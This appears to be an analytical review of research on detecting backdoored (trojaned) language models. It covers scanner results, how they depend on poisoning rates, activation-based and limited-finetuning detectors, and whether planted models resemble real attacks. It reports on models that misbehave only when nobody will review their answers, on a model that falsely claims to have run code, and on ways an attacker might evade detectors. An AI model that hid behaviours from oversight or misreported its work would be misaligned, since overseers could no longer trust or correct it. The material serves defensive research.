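The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Its true false-positive rate could still be far from zero, because a scanner with a rate of 21% would have a one in 20 chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the cut-off because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

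The scanner also detected five of the six models that write vulnerable code. For one of them, it recovered a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a loose variant of the trigger. A fragment that starts an unsafe command might have the same effect on a clean model, but they report results for the 13 clean models only on the test for fixed responses.

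The scanner assumes no knowledge of the trojan, but it used different weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ and different final tests for the two tasks. Someone with an unknown model would have to run both versions, and either could wrongly flag a clean model.

### How much the scanner depends on the recipe

The first step fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned data. Half of these models' training examples were poisoned, and a trojan rarely needs that many. *PEFTGuard* poisoned 5% of the training examples for its adapters.

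Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that trojaned models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs from the models with the fixed response, depending on the base model, and in 42% to 51% of outputs from the other six. But a model that only imitated its training prompts would produce the trigger half of the time. The outputs also resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which is partly to be expected because every poisoned example for the first task has the same trigger and the same long, repetitive answer.

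The share of poisoned data therefore matters a lot. If a model reproduced its training prompts in proportion, the trigger would appear in about 255 of the 510 outputs with half of the data poisoned, in about 25 with 5% poisoned, and probably in none with 0.1% poisoned. The second step also works only if the trigger recurs often enough to stand out.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this kind of extraction on their own trojan. The trigger appeared in about 5% of the training data, and they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers were types of message rather than fixed strings, which may also have made extraction harder.

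Microsoft (2026) lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trojan has a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Whether planted models resemble real attacks

The planted models are examples of an attack in which someone fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and uploads the result. A careless attacker may even use narrow data and poison a large share of it, because both make the trojan easy to insert.

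Tests on other people's models support this case if those models are independent of the evaluators' own. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected both trojaned models they had downloaded. However, these came from the researcher whose dataset they had used for 39 of their own models, so the trigger and response were the same as in those 39.

Haselhorst and colleagues combined their own trojaned models with several from other groups, covering five model families and several ways of inserting the behaviour, so that no single pipeline artifact could explain their results. Their method fine-tunes a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for new prompts where the two models' activations still differ. Because it compares prompts within one suspect model, an artifact that affects all prompts equally doesn't affect the comparison.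 For a trojan triggered by gushing messages about Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 3.7 above. For another group's copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent, triggered prompts scored 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones and near misses scored 6 above.

There is also some evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a suspect on open examples of a bad behaviour while updating only a small part of an adapter or of the model. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up faster. They score this as

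$$R=\frac{\text{behaviour after training a fraction } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour after training all of them}}.$$

They first made five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and the other always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the two models in a pair, but limited training did so in all five pairs. They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes pretends to have run code, a behaviour nobody had planted. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, so a test of one model and three behaviours is not conclusive, but the result doesn't depend on a particular method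 of planting behaviours.

The main objection to planted models concerns their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. Some detection methods have already failed to transfer to more realistic settings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that its tools, which search a model's activations for triggers with a meaning, such as a certain year, recovered them only from toy models.

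An attacker who expects a scan also has reason to dilute the poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to trojan a model stays nearly constant as models grow, so the poisoned share of a large training set could be tiny. They also point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, much as TrojAI did with spurious triggers.

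An attacker who adapts to a detector doesn't always evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows their detection method and trains the trojaned model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. This training did not hide the trojan without weakening the trojan behaviour.

Part of the disagreement is about what the models are supposed to represent. They are reasonable evidence about low-effort fine-tuning attacks, and much weaker evidence about a model that becomes deceptive during ordinary training, the case Anthropic cautioned about. A careful attacker is an intermediate case, which a builder could cover by varying how much unrelated data is mixed with the trojan data. The builder would plant the same trojan in models trained with no unrelated data, with an equal amount, and with a hundred times as much, and would give each a clean partner trained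 on the same texts with harmless answers. If a detector's ROC-AUC fell as the amount of unrelated data grew while the ASR stayed high, its success on the models without unrelated data would be little evidence that it could detect a trojan from an attacker who can add that data.
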